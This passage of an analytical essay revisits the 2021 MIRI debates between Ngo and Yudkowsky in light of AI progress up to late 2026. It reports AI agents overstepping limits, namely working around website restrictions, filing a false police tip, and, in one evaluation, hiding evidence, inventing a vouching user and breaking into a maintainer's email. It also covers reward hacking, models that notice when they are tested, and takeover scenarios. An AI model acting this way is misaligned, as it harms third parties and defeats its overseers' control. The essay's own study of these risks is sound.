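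Nobody tested the effect of size alone. Developers built bigger networks, but they also trained them by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, gave them tools and let them reason at length before answering. Reasoning at length is roughly the kind of dial Yudkowsky had in mind, so the change fits his view. The change was modest, though, since developers still train huge neural networks by gradient descent. On 4 October 2021 Yudkowsky said that this wouldn't last if the world kept going for another ten or twenty years, while Ngo doubted that there would be another shift as big as the one to deep learning. Five years later there has been no shift that big, but Yudkowsky's ten to twenty years have not passed.

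The new training weakens one of Ngo's reasons for hope, which was that GPT-3 had learned to reason without having to act. The 2026 models reason far better, in good part because their training does involve acting, so GPT-3 is no longer typical.

### Science papers and the village idiot

On 4 October, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed how far AI could get in science without deep thought. Yudkowsky was pretty sure that GPT-4 would not start writing reasonable, correct science papers. His answer was still "largely 'nope'" for GPT-5, which he pictured as GPT-3 with more layers and more training. He couldn't absolutely rule out that within five years people would get correct papers from a machine that had 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour, but he said it would surprise him.

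In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which it had used to find a new proof about Ramsey numbers, according to the timeline on the website of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Ramsey numbers measure how large a network must be for a certain pattern to be unavoidable. In May OpenAI announced that one of its models had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, and in October it released hundreds of new results at once. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, counts 706 results, and Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, counts 722 manuscripts.

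Yudkowsky's literal forecast hasn't been proven wrong, because it was about a different machine and about science, where a paper usually needs experiments. But anyone who took it to mean that AI wouldn't be doing correct original work by now would have been badly wrong about mathematics.

Yudkowsky said in advance that if AI did start writing correct papers, he would ask whether it had learned shallow things that added up to something deep. On its own, this reply lets him explain any result. Either the papers don't appear, as he predicted, or they appear and the system must have been deep. But on 5 September he had described a way to confirm that a system has only memorised patterns, which is to show that it fails on a problem slightly outside its training data. By that test, models that settle open problems aren't shallow at mathematics, since there was no finished answer for them to memorise.

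Ngo did better on a related question. He claimed that before AGI arrives, AI will be better at scientific research than a "village idiot", which he rephrased as a person at the 10th percentile of intelligence. Yudkowsky suspected that AI without much general intelligence couldn't be trained to that level, which Ngo called a strong prediction. AI now does mathematical research that hardly any human could do. Yudkowsky's prediction could still hold if today's models count as generally intelligent. But he also mostly expected less than five years between "weirdly ~human AGI" and AI that would destroy the world if somebody turned it up, and that period would already have begun.

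### Cars, companions and the economy

Yudkowsky said on 5 September that it wouldn't surprise him in the least if the world ended before self-driving cars went on sale to the mass market. He gave more than half his probability to scenarios in which AI companies could build such a car if they chose to, but the world ended while people were still arguing about whether to allow it on the roads. In a conversation with Ngo on 14 September, he went further, saying he expected "AGI to kill everyone before self-driving cars are commercialized". Two months later he called that statement incautious and suggested "would very tentatively guess" instead.

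Waymo's driverless taxis now give more than half a million rides a week, as Fortune reported in November 2026 in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. The 14 September wording of the forecast is therefore wrong. The earlier wording is harder to fault, since Waymo sells rides and not cars. Regulators have restricted the service somewhat, and on 11 November California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars had entered a construction closure. But they had already let the service grow large, which Yudkowsky hadn't expected to happen in time. The forecast was also odd because nobody would have been alive to see it come true.

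Ngo asked Yudkowsky what the most impressive technology to reach the market before AGI killed everyone would be. Yudkowsky called this incredibly hard to predict. Pressed for a rough guess, he offered a "scifi scenario" of online anime companions that hold impressively humanlike conversations, because nobody would need a regulator's approval to launch them. Ngo had expected something more advanced.

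AI companions did appear, and investors once valued the best-known service, Character.AI, at more than $1 billion. Yudkowsky was less accurate about the business. In October 2021 he had talked of easy $36 billion profits in a field that was hard to regulate. Character.AI faced lawsuits over the deaths of minors who used it, and in October 2026 it announced its bankruptcy, Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In December the company announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction for a little over $32 million. Companions were also much too modest a guess at the most impressive thing AI would do, though he hadn't meant them as an upper limit.

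Yudkowsky expected world output to stay on its old trend until the world ended. This is the one forecast he made firmer on rereading. In September he didn't feel "Confident" about it, but in November he wrote that he would be very pleasantly surprised by five years in which AI could dramatically raise output and people actually used it to do so. World output is still growing at its usual pace, so he is right so far. This is only weak evidence against Ngo's or Christiano's views, because neither had forecast a boom by 2026.

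### Mathematics by shallow means

On 4 October, Ngo made what he labelled an advance prediction, that "math is like go and therefore can be done shallowly". He thought this would take new techniques, but a smaller change than the one from chess programs to Go programs. Yudkowsky also had the sense that mathematics is shallower than science, though perhaps not as shallow as Go. He said he would be amazed if keeping up with the far reaches of human mathematics proved harder for AI than developing its own nanotechnology. Both therefore expected AI to succeed at mathematics before science, but neither gave a date.

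In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and it had written out the whole result in Lean, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, tightly limits how much the number of primes below a given size can differ from a standard estimate.

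The proof is a Lean library of 17 million lines. Within a day, dozens of people had compiled it and several independent programs had checked it, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that it is correct. Hardly anyone had expected a proof so soon. Williams reports that a panel of superforecasters, people with strong prediction records, had given a 10% chance that any further Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis might come in 2050.

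A correct proof doesn't settle whether the AI worked by shallow means. The proof's length, more than 250,000 pages in Häggström's account, suggests a vast number of small steps. But Alpöge credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), and that sounds more like insight. Yudkowsky had said in 2021 that a mathematician built like GPT-3 would need some outer framework to tell it where to search. Alpöge did part of that job himself, guiding the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together.

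### A prover without plans for the world

Ngo's bolder idea was a superhuman theorem prover without real-world goals, in which one system would set problems and another would solve them. Yudkowsky had accepted that such a prover might be possible, and that a shallow mind might, for example, prove the ABC conjecture, a hard problem about whole numbers, by memorising patterns through self-play and searching very deeply.

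Both views therefore allowed for superhuman mathematics without a catastrophe, though Ngo expected it by default and Yudkowsky only found it plausible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ngo's view gave this outcome 80% and Yudkowsky's 50%. A reader who had trusted them equally should now favour Ngo's view by

0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 62%

Ngo was not describing a system like Claude, which also writes software, uses websites and talks to people, so even this modest gain rests on a mistaken comparison. DeepMind's more specialised system scored lower at the 2024 Olympiad than its general model did a year later. The strongest AI systems at mathematics turned out to be good at many other things, which looks a lot like Yudkowsky's example of red and blue cars. But their developers deliberately trained them on those other things, so nobody has learned from Claude what training on theorems alone would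 produce.

LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* describes an old thought experiment in which an AI asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis turns the whole solar system into computing hardware, exterminating humanity along the way. Claude did nothing like this, but it also lacked the ability to. A more realistic possibility, which some people considered during 2026, was that AI agents would look for bugs in Lean and exploit them instead of writing real proofs. Breitner (2026), who wrote one of the programs that checked the Riemann proof, says in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an agent try this unless somebody explicitly asked it to. This slightly supports Ngo's view.

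Models have behaved less well in other settings. In October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes unintended actions Claude took on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, which Fortune covered in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

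In 2021 Ngo suggested that if developers trained an AI on a lot of data that rewarded obedience, obedience would become about as strong in it as the survival instinct is in humans. He admitted that humans often act against that instinct, but called obedience of that strength a pretty good starting point. Yudkowsky asked whether he meant as strong as the human instinct to maximise genetic fitness, which people hardly have. A model that usually does as it is told and sometimes bypasses a barrier is closer to Ngo's comparison than to Yudkowsky's.

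The incidents also fit the step in Soares's argument where a planner that is good at getting around obstacles gets around people's restrictions too. But they aren't good evidence of a hidden long-term goal. A model that developers have rewarded for finishing tasks might push past a barrier because doing so finished tasks in training. The incidents mainly count against the view that obedience would come easily, and Ngo hadn't made that strong a claim.

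### Agents that lose the thread

Ngo also imagined an AI scientist trained on experiments that last hours or days. It would reason very well over that span, but if it ran for a week or a month it would forget what it was doing, because it hadn't been trained to remember for that long. He thought developers could get this limit automatically by training agents where a long attention span brought no benefit. Yudkowsky pointed to Transformer-XL, a language model that, as he remembered it, was trained on stretches of about 380 tokens (words or parts of words) and then handled about 4,000. Having seen a tenfold increase, he wouldn't be surprised by a hundredfold one. Ngo said he would be a little surprised.

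*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, estimates that in October the company's research agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Ngo had given a good sketch of systems that are impressive over short stretches and unreliable beyond them.

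However, it is becoming less effective as a safety measure. The figure rose from 23% in March to 46%. Ngo's limit depended on developers leaving long tasks out of training, but they have strong commercial reasons to include them.

### Good news or a warning

Yudkowsky took the Riemann proof as a warning. In comments that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he compares it to a private company announcing that it has enriched a million tons of uranium to 15%. Nobody can make a bomb from that, but the same process might soon produce material for one. He expects the methods behind the proof to work for "anything you can definitely test", which includes making AI better at making AI.

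Yudkowsky's 2026 statement sounds more alarmed than his 2021 remark to Ngo that a shallow mind might prove the ABC conjecture, but the two positions are compatible. In 2021 he was discussing what goals a prover might have, and in 2026 he was worried about what else developers could do with their methods. He had already named the Riemann hypothesis as a dangerous threshold in an earlier post, which *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (Snider, 2026) reproduces.

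Snider agrees that powerful AI is coming soon but thinks it was lucky that AI became superhuman at research before it could act on its own across the real world, even though the laboratories were training it for both. He adds that AI hasn't failed in a way MIRI had long feared, where its abilities spread to new areas but its alignment doesn't.

If Snider is right about the order, the world is in something like the period of half-capable AI that Ngo had placed much of his hope in and Yudkowsky had "allowed" but not expected. This favours Ngo more than any single item in the table does, because people can now study systems that do valuable research and sometimes misbehave. It is unclear whether they will learn enough before the period ends, and the speed of AI progress over the past year favours Yudkowsky.

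None of this bears on his claim about very capable planners. His threshold for those was making two strawberries identical down to their cells. On 14 September he explained that this would require an AI to invent a whole engineering discipline in a field where detailed simulations take too much compute to run in large numbers. Mathematics is very different from such a field. One of the programs listed in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) checked the entire proof in under half an hour. Williams raises the possibility that this sort of ability doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and code, so that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

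Yudkowsky's one prediction about the inside of such systems was that networks that solve lots of novel problems will weigh outcomes by their probability. AI now solves hundreds of novel problems, at least in mathematics, so researchers have suitable models to examine. They would have to look at how the models choose between conflicting plans, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how the model decided what to try next.

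## Later written statements of the case and how far the disagreement became clearer

Ngo was the first to put his case in writing. By 25 September 2021 he had spent most of the debate questioning Yudkowsky's beliefs, so he set out his own in a document that the others could comment on line by line.

He argued that memorising patterns and understanding them lie on a continuum. To store more and more patterns, a network has to detect what they have in common, and if the patterns come from the real world, it gradually builds a model of that world. Yudkowsky wrote "Correct" in the margin, but added that someone could believe this and still doubt that systems like GPT-3 would ever generalise as deeply as humans do from so few examples. This disagreement was much narrower than the one in the chats about deep and shallow patterns, and the two men could identify it without sharing each other's intuitions.

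Ngo also said that most of his probability of catastrophe came from training that rewards systems for reaching long-term goals in rich environments. He assigned less to training systems to predict text and other data, or rewarding them for doing well on bounded tasks. He thought training on long-term goals was a long way off, because feedback from the real world is slow and good artificial environments are hard to build. Yudkowsky didn't expect the difficulty of building environments to delay developers for long, since posing a hard problem usually takes less work than solving it.

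Another marginal note corrected a misreading that had lasted through three chat sessions. Ngo had written that Yudkowsky didn't seem to expect superhuman theorem-proving before AGI. Yudkowsky answered, "I'm pretty fine with something proving the Riemann Hypothesis before the world ends". He was less ready to accept that an AI would design nanomachinery before then, which he called a different order of problem and the only one of the two that leads to a pivotal act. He gave no date, but as of December 2026 this answer has held up much better than his remarks about science papers.

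Beth Barnes, another AI safety researcher, objected to Ngo's claim that acting in the world would be about as hard for an AI trained only to answer questions as learning science is for chimpanzees. She thought it quite plausible that predicting the world and influencing it have far more in common than living among chimpanzees and doing science. Her point is close to Yudkowsky's comparison of red and blue cars, but she didn't rely on any theory of consequentialism. Ngo replied that Yudkowsky's position was too strong for her point to support, and Barnes said she hadn't been trying to defend him.

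### Questions from readers

In the closing question session on LessWrong, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations AMA discussion*, a reader asked why Yudkowsky's opponents so often called some future "not absurd" instead of describing the one they expected. Christiano answered that he thinks in probabilities spread over many futures, rather as if he were drawing random samples. He suspected Yudkowsky of "overselling" his way of thinking about the future, but attributed more of the trouble to differences in how they communicate. He also noticed that Yudkowsky believes in strong regularities across all these futures, so an argument over whether some future is plausible quickly becomes an argument over whether the regularity is real.

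Yudkowsky had raised one such regularity in the last log. He told Shah that "any consistent reasonable story about underlying mechanisms" gives a less optimistic forecast than one made by freely combining the features one would like the future to have. He worried that people could learn this only from a kind of life experience that is hard to get. Shah said he didn't understand why it would be true of any consistent story.

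Part of it doesn't take life experience at all. Suppose an AI can be strong enough to save the world (1 point) or not (0), and safe (1 point) or not (0). Someone who combines the features freely can imagine an AI with both, worth 2 points. If the strong AIs are exactly the unsafe ones, every consistent story is worth 1 point. In general,

best consistent story ≤ best free combination

One commenter made the same correction, that Yudkowsky should have said "no more optimistic" instead of "less". But the constraint also rules out the worst combination, an AI that is neither strong nor safe, so the average is 1 point with or without it. The rule is therefore a good warning to someone who has picked the most hopeful value of every feature, but not to someone who averages over many futures, as Christiano said he did. It would apply to him only if his samples had hidden inconsistencies that made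 them more hopeful.

Shah did something similar for the pivotal act. He was aiming for an outcome in which researchers find a way to align AI that requires few extra resources, nearly everybody uses it, and regulation covers the rest. He expected Yudkowsky to reply that this was a pivotal act and that it depended on an alignment method of this kind, which nobody would have in time. Shah therefore thought the real question was whether researchers could find such a method, and perhaps whether people would be sensible enough to adopt it. When he talked to Yudkowsky, he argued about those questions rather than the phrase "pivotal act".

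Shah also said he had wanted the conversations to give him a new model of AI that he actually believed. He said this would have been worth more to him than the rest of a year's work, particularly since Yudkowsky's model implied that his research was useless. He hadn't much expected it, and it didn't happen. But he was confident that he would now do significantly better at a paraphrase test of Yudkowsky's views. This self-report isn't strong evidence, though it fits the passable grade Soares gave him.

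One reader of the first log could see that some fool might run a powerful planner unsafely, but the argument that nobody could easily run one safely "still isn't reaching me somehow". He asked why rewarding aligned answers wouldn't make an AI aligned beyond the point where people can check it, if rewarding competent answers makes it competent beyond that point. Another commenter replied that almost any complicated long-term reward teaches competence, while very few teach alignment, and one that comes close may still teach the wrong thing. The reader then wrote that an imperfect reward might produce good behaviour while the AI was weaker than its teachers and something strange once it was stronger, much as power changes people. He had moved towards Yudkowsky's conclusion after a handful of comments, without doing any homework, through an argument about rewards and power that didn't mention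 utility or coherence.

One later reviewer on LessWrong, who already agreed with the first log's main arguments and found them obvious, called the log perhaps the best of the series but thought there was something "closed off" about the arguments. He worried that people in the field couldn't absorb them because so many jobs and so much funding depended on the arguments being false.

### Yudkowsky's list

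In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, the list of reasons that people had been asking him for. Yudkowsky (2022) says that he had failed several times to write a well-organised version, because people arrive with different hopes and each wants a different point addressed first. He gave up and published 43 numbered points, which he called a poorly organised list of rants.

In the preamble, Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept an AGI that carried out a pivotal task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He was not, as people often think, asking for provable safety or for an AI that shares every human value. He also repeated that nothing on the list was impossible in principle, given a hundred years and unlimited retries. This caveat affects how to read the points themselves, which are blunter than what he had said to Ngo. In 2021 he accepted that somebody could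 in principle build a driver for red cars that was incapable of driving blue ones, but in point 8 he wrote flatly that you can't.

The list does supply an argument that was missing from the conversation with Shah. Yudkowsky had expected an AI's abilities to carry over to new situations better than its corrigibility, and Shah had seen no strong reason for the difference. Point 21 gives a reason. Training corrects an AI's false beliefs about the world because they lead to failed predictions, but it doesn't correct a bad goal that happens to produce perfect scores on every test. There is also roughly one right answer to what the world is like, but no limit to the number of goals that fit the same tests. Anyone can accept or dispute this argument. A critic might argue that developers can keep adding tests, or that most of the goals that pass a good set of tests are good enough, which is more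 or less what Shah thought.

Point 22 of "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" improves less on the dialogues. It attributes general intelligence to a "relatively simple core structure", says alignment has no counterpart, and cites the fact that humans can walk on the Moon. Yudkowsky had struggled to get this idea across to Ngo in September. The claim is now clear, but the list doesn't describe the structure, so readers have no more reason to believe the claim than Ngo had.

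On corrigibility, Yudkowsky replaced the exercises with a comparison. He said that training a capable planner to accept correction is like taking a system that has learned the general logic of arithmetic and teaching it that, as a special case, 222 + 222 = 555. The system may learn to give that answer on the training problems, but it will probably stop when the problems become very different. The comparison is clear, but it assumes that accepting correction conflicts with planning as sharply as 222 + 222 = 555 conflicts with arithmetic.

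Near the end of the list, Yudkowsky returned to what he couldn't pass on, which had changed again. It was now the ability to notice lethal problems unprompted, which he had used to work out the list himself. He called this ability "an opaque piece of cognitive machinery to me" and didn't know how to train it into others. He wrote that reading the list couldn't make anyone a core alignment researcher, because that took "the ability to spontaneously write it from scratch without anybody else prompting you". Since nobody else had written it, he concluded that only one person could.

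In September 2021 the missing understanding was an insight into consequentialism, and in November it was a feeling for what happens in difficult projects. Both concerned AI or engineering. The 2022 version concerns who is fit to do research, and its test is whether a person could write the list unprompted. A reader can agree with every technical point and still fail, and nobody could pass once the list was public. The test also treats not having written such a list as a likely sign of inability, though a capable researcher might have had something more useful to do.

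### Christiano's reply

Christiano (2022) replied the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, deliberately using the same rambling style. The reply opens with substantial agreements. He thought that powerful AI had a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, that systems capable of this might exist soon, that there might be no clear warning, and that the world might respond in a totally unproductive way even if everyone agreed about the danger.

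Christiano disagreed mostly about what follows from the points he accepted. He agreed that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but accused Yudkowsky of sliding from this to the claim that they can't learn much from earlier failures. Christiano expected them to learn a great deal from those failures. He thought the idea of a pivotal act was misguided, since aligned AI could reduce the danger gradually by speeding up alignment research and showing people what the risks are. He also called Yudkowsky's reasoning about the deep nature of consequentialism too sloppy to reach correct conclusions, and thought that anyone who pressed hard on the key points would soon reach details Yudkowsky couldn't easily defend to a smart, disinterested audience.

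Christiano also rejected the claim that nobody else could have written the list. An earlier ARC report described at least ten difficulties that he considered as serious as Yudkowsky's twenty or so technical ones, about half of which were also on Yudkowsky's list. This is the best evidence against point 41, but it isn't conclusive, because Christiano had been arguing with Yudkowsky for years and so had hardly worked unprompted. Still, if Yudkowsky disqualified everyone he has talked to, his test would be impossible to pass.

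Shah commented that he would have actively agreed with almost all of Christiano's points if he had seen them without attribution. Ngo agreed strongly with many of them. He added that in his own debate with Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky had seemed confused that Ngo cared so much about advance predictions, which made Ngo think Yudkowsky's intuitions were less solid than Yudkowsky believed. Ngo allowed that Yudkowsky might have strong private intuitions about how intelligence works, but thought it was then up to him to say so prominently, so that others could take it into account.

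Other people could restate the list. One reader reorganised it in *Summary of "AGI Ruin"*, and Rob Bensinger later cut the case down to ten points in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, because he thought the original gave too much attention to open technical problems and too little to the basics. In the comments on the list, one reader argued that many researchers ignore pivotal acts because they expect a slow takeoff, in which no project gets far enough ahead to perform one. Another suggested that little disagreement remains once people agree on the speed of takeoff, though Christiano's later statements give some reason to doubt that.

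### A blender with a goal

In 2022 Yudkowsky also had a long chat with Scott Alexander, who had reviewed parts of the debate on his blog. Alexander asked why Yudkowsky considered GPT-2, an early language model, less consequentialist than a human, even though it pursued the "goal" of imitating text so consistently.

Yudkowsky answered with the example of a blender, which can be very good at blending apples without having a goal. A different blender might spit out oranges, push itself off the counter, burn open the drawer where you keep your fruit, and blend the apples it finds there. If it did this in several houses, from different starting positions, Yudkowsky would say it had some consequentialism in it. He gave similar signs for AlphaGo, which he considered consequentialist only within the narrow world of Go. He would consider it more consequentialist if, without being trained to, it played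 badly on purpose so that people would keep playing and it could win more games, or copied itself onto poorly defended servers.

The test is whether a system reaches similar ends from different starting points, in a way that would be unlikely if nothing were steering. Ngo had needed such a test in September 2021, when he looked at a cat and couldn't tell whether he was seeing what Yudkowsky saw. Two people can write down beforehand what they will count as the same end and then watch the system. They may still argue about borderline cases, but an agent that gives up money out of honour is now an example only if it ends up somewhere in particular. Yudkowsky had moved in this direction under the first log, where he asked a reader to forget the word "consequentialist" and think only about the work of steering towards outcomes.

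Alexander had begun with children. Parents who punish a child for stealing usually get a child with some real aversion to theft, and not merely a fear of getting caught. Why wouldn't an AI learn the same lesson? Yudkowsky replied that children come with inborn parts that make this lesson easy, and estimated how much information those parts can take up. The human genome has 3 billion letters of 2 bits each, or 750 megabytes. If a tenth of that does anything, and a tenth of the working part wires the brain, the wiring instructions come to

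750 MB × 0.1 × 0.1 = 7.5 MB

Evolution shaped those few megabytes of genetic information among people who traded, cheated and caught cheaters. Gradient descent works on a network many thousands of times larger, with a different history, so the same punishments need not produce the same morals.

Alexander objected that if an engineer gave a computer the brain's structure and a child's experiences, the result should be the same. After rereading the exchange, he saw that he had confused two kinds of learning, by evolution over millions of years and by a child over one lifetime. An AI's training has to do both at once. Yudkowsky confirmed that this would cause the confusion, and Alexander left to rethink his questions. He didn't say that he now agreed, but through ordinary questions and answers they had found the particular mistake in a little over an hour.

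### The risk in machine-learning terms

Ngo wrote *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* with Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann. The paper makes a case for serious risk in the vocabulary of people who train neural networks. According to a blog review, *Alignment, Goals, and The Gut-Head Gap*, it argues that reinforcement learning might lead an AGI to exploit flaws in its rewards while hiding this from people, acquire goals that reach beyond its training, and seek power to achieve those goals.

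Each claim has a small present-day example or a familiar argument behind it, which readers can follow without being able to see utility functions in a cat. For example, researchers trained a system to grab a ball with a claw, and it learned to hold the claw between the ball and the camera so that it looked like a grab. InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English, also followed them in French, so it had learned something broader than its task.

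The reviewer accepted most of the paper's argument, but asked why an AI that helps run a supermarket chain, which might have slightly wrong goals, would have goals broad enough to threaten civilisation. A man who wants to be a good father needs some money, but he doesn't therefore want all the money in the world. The reviewer asked for a theory that predicts how far an AI's desire for influence will grow. Soares had given a partial answer in his notes on laser-like plans, but it depended on the AI having to do something as hard as saving the world. Leaving that premise out gains the paper readers, but also removes the part of Yudkowsky's argument that was supposed to explain why moderate goals wouldn't stay moderate.

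Yudkowsky and Soares took the opposite course in their 2025 book for the general public. Aaronson (2026) calls its title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, self-explanatory. The title is a forecast that a listener can easily accept or reject. In 2021 Yudkowsky repeatedly added "by default" and "on our current trajectory" to Ngo's summaries. The book includes a similar condition, since it is about superintelligence built with anything like today's methods, but the cover does not.

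### Christiano in November 2026

On 9 November 2026 Christiano began a series of three lectures in Toronto by saying that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and are in control, and people who want to stop them are as helpless as a private citizen who wants to stop the US military. He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development went ahead as fast as possible.

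This was a large change. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as a longstanding believer in a relatively gradual takeoff that people would make safe. His stated reasons for the change suggest that he had not come to share Yudkowsky's understanding.

The first is speed. When he joined the OpenAI nonprofit's board in September, Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that AI might soon do all of AI research, with each improvement supplying more and better researchers for the next. He was very unsure when this would happen, and thought it could take anywhere from several months to several years. Yudkowsky was defending this idea, recursive self-improvement, in 2008. But Christiano didn't need to borrow it, because he had already described AI research repeatedly doubling its pace in a 2018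 essay.

His second reason is that developers reward AI agents for scoring as high as possible, which may teach the agents to seek power and cover their tracks in pursuit of whatever goes with reward. He said that people had long thought this possible in theory and that recent incidents showed it was more than theory. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports the example he used. In a safety evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. When a human maintainer got in its way, the agent hid the evidence, invented a user to vouch for the code, and broke into the maintainer's email. In 2021 Ngo had expected compelling examples of misalignment to make the case for caution much stronger, and one of his fellow optimists was now using an example that way.

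Yudkowsky had made the point about rewards too, both to Shah and in his list. But Christiano, who had helped invent the method of training AI on people's ratings, had worried about its limits for years, and the incidents gave him evidence of them.

The rest of Christiano's case is about companies and governments. In an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said that the laboratories' security is too weak, so if one of them built something frightening and paused, somebody might steal it and carry on. That resembles Yudkowsky's deadline, after which too many groups have AGI. Because of this risk, Christiano wants the laboratories to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect them: "I think they should stop that right now," he says in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). According to *Expert warns AI could create confusion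 to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), he added in the lectures that AI systems can tell when people are testing them, and that a hostile one could play governments, companies and the public off against each other. None of these reports of his reasons mentions coherence, deep patterns or the unnaturalness of corrigibility.

The numbers he gave Patel help to locate what is left of the disagreement. He saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, and in that case a takeover risk of significantly more than 10% over the same year. If nearly all of that risk comes from superintelligence, the risk once it exists is more than

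0.10 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 30%

Soares's 2021 estimates imply about 90% for the corresponding steps (0.95 × 0.95), though they cover the period up to 2070 rather than a single year. Christiano's "significantly more" could close some of the gap. Still, Christiano now takes a very fast takeoff seriously but doesn't seem to think it almost guarantees disaster, so the dispute was never only about takeoff speed.

| Disputed point | In 2021 | Clearest later form | Who moved |
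|---|---|---|---|
| Why hard tasks are alike | Deep patterns that take exercises to see | General intelligence has a simple core | No speaker on record |
| Whether alignment carries over as well as ability | Yudkowsky expected ability to carry over and corrigibility not to | Training corrects false beliefs, but not bad goals that pass every test | At least one reader |
| Learning from failure | The first serious mistake kills everyone | Christiano: true, but earlier failures will teach people a lot | Neither side |
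| Pivotal act | One project must stop all the others | Shah: can people find cheap alignment in time? | Neither side |
| Speed of takeoff | Christiano expected a visible boom first | He gives superintelligence within a year one chance in three | Christiano |
| Danger from reward training | Ngo thought the worst kind was a long way off | Christiano: recent incidents show the danger is real | Christiano, on urgency |

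Christiano's change of view on takeoff is substantial. If superintelligence arrived by late 2027 and transformed the economy soon afterwards, there would be no time for the four-year doubling of world output that his 2018 test for a slow takeoff requires, and Yudkowsky would have been right that there would be no such run-up. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, summarises the kind of takeover Christiano now considers possible within six to twelve months, in which a swarm of agents takes over the AI company it runs in, spreads billions of copies of itself through the internet's infrastructure, and overthrows the government.

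Christiano told Patel that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. Better grading and fewer exploitable rewards should help for the next few generations of models. He hopes AI systems will then work out how to align their successors during the intelligence explosion. This is much the same as the pivotal act that Ngo proposed in 2021 and Yudkowsky rejected.

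## How much a listener should believe an expert who cannot explain

Christiano came to fear an AI takeover without adopting Yudkowsky's understanding of intelligence, so his change of mind doesn't settle whether that understanding is real. Most people will never do the exercises Yudkowsky recommends, but they still have to decide how much more worried to be because someone who has thought about AI for decades says he can see something they can't.

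How far listeners can check the expert's claims depends on why he hasn't shared his grounds for them. He gave four kinds of reason in the conversations and afterwards.

| Why the grounds stay unshared | Main episodes | What a listener can still check |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker can't put them into words | What hard tasks have in common; how to notice lethal problems unprompted | Whether he beats other people at tasks that need the skill |
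| The listener lacks practice | Seeing consequentialism in a cat or a chain of arithmetic | Whether people who practise separately come to agree |
| The explanation would take too long | The write-up with Cotra; the posts on how far to trust ideas like expected utility | Any single step, explained in full |
| The speaker chooses silence | What GPT-3 was missing; the pivotal act he preferred | A trusted insider's opinion, or a sealed prediction |

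In the first session with Ngo, Yudkowsky gave three reasons for not getting a single idea across, the pattern that hard tasks share: he couldn't explain it, a learner might need homework, and he didn't want to cover so much ground again in a chat. All three may have been true, but a listener who gets past one obstacle can then run into another. So it helps to ask at the start which one matters most and what would count as getting past it.

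People with real skills often can't describe them. An experienced nurse may sense that a baby has an infection before she can say what she noticed, and a hospital can check her hunches against blood tests. Yudkowsky thought he could quickly see why a proposed design for a safe AI would fail. Someone could have tested this without asking him to explain anything, by showing him and other researchers toy agents whose behaviour a computer had already worked out and recording who spotted the failures.

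Understanding that comes from practice is hard for an outsider to check. If ten people did the money-pump exercises separately and then sorted new examples the same way, they would have learned to recognize something. But what they learned might still not be true of AI, just as trained astrologers can agree about a horoscope that is false. People who find the idea plausible are also more likely to finish the exercises, so agreement among those who finish may partly reflect what they already believed.

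When an explanation is hard to give only because it is long, a listener can ask for a few steps at random. If one step in twenty is bad, ten random checks have about a 40% chance of finding a bad one (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40), so finding none is only modestly reassuring. Some of the steps Yudkowsky spelled out, such as the one about the hypothetical planner, were among his most convincing arguments, but he chose them himself, so they were not a random sample.

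A speaker who wants to keep a secret can still leave evidence that others can check later. A computer can turn a document into a short code, called a hash, that nobody can practically turn back into the text. Yudkowsky could have published the hash of a list of what GPT-3 lacked, then released the list once AI companies had found everything on it. Anyone could then have confirmed that the list produced the same hash. This would have eased his dilemma about disclosure, but it would not have helped Ngo in 2021.

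### The insight that David Lewis lacked

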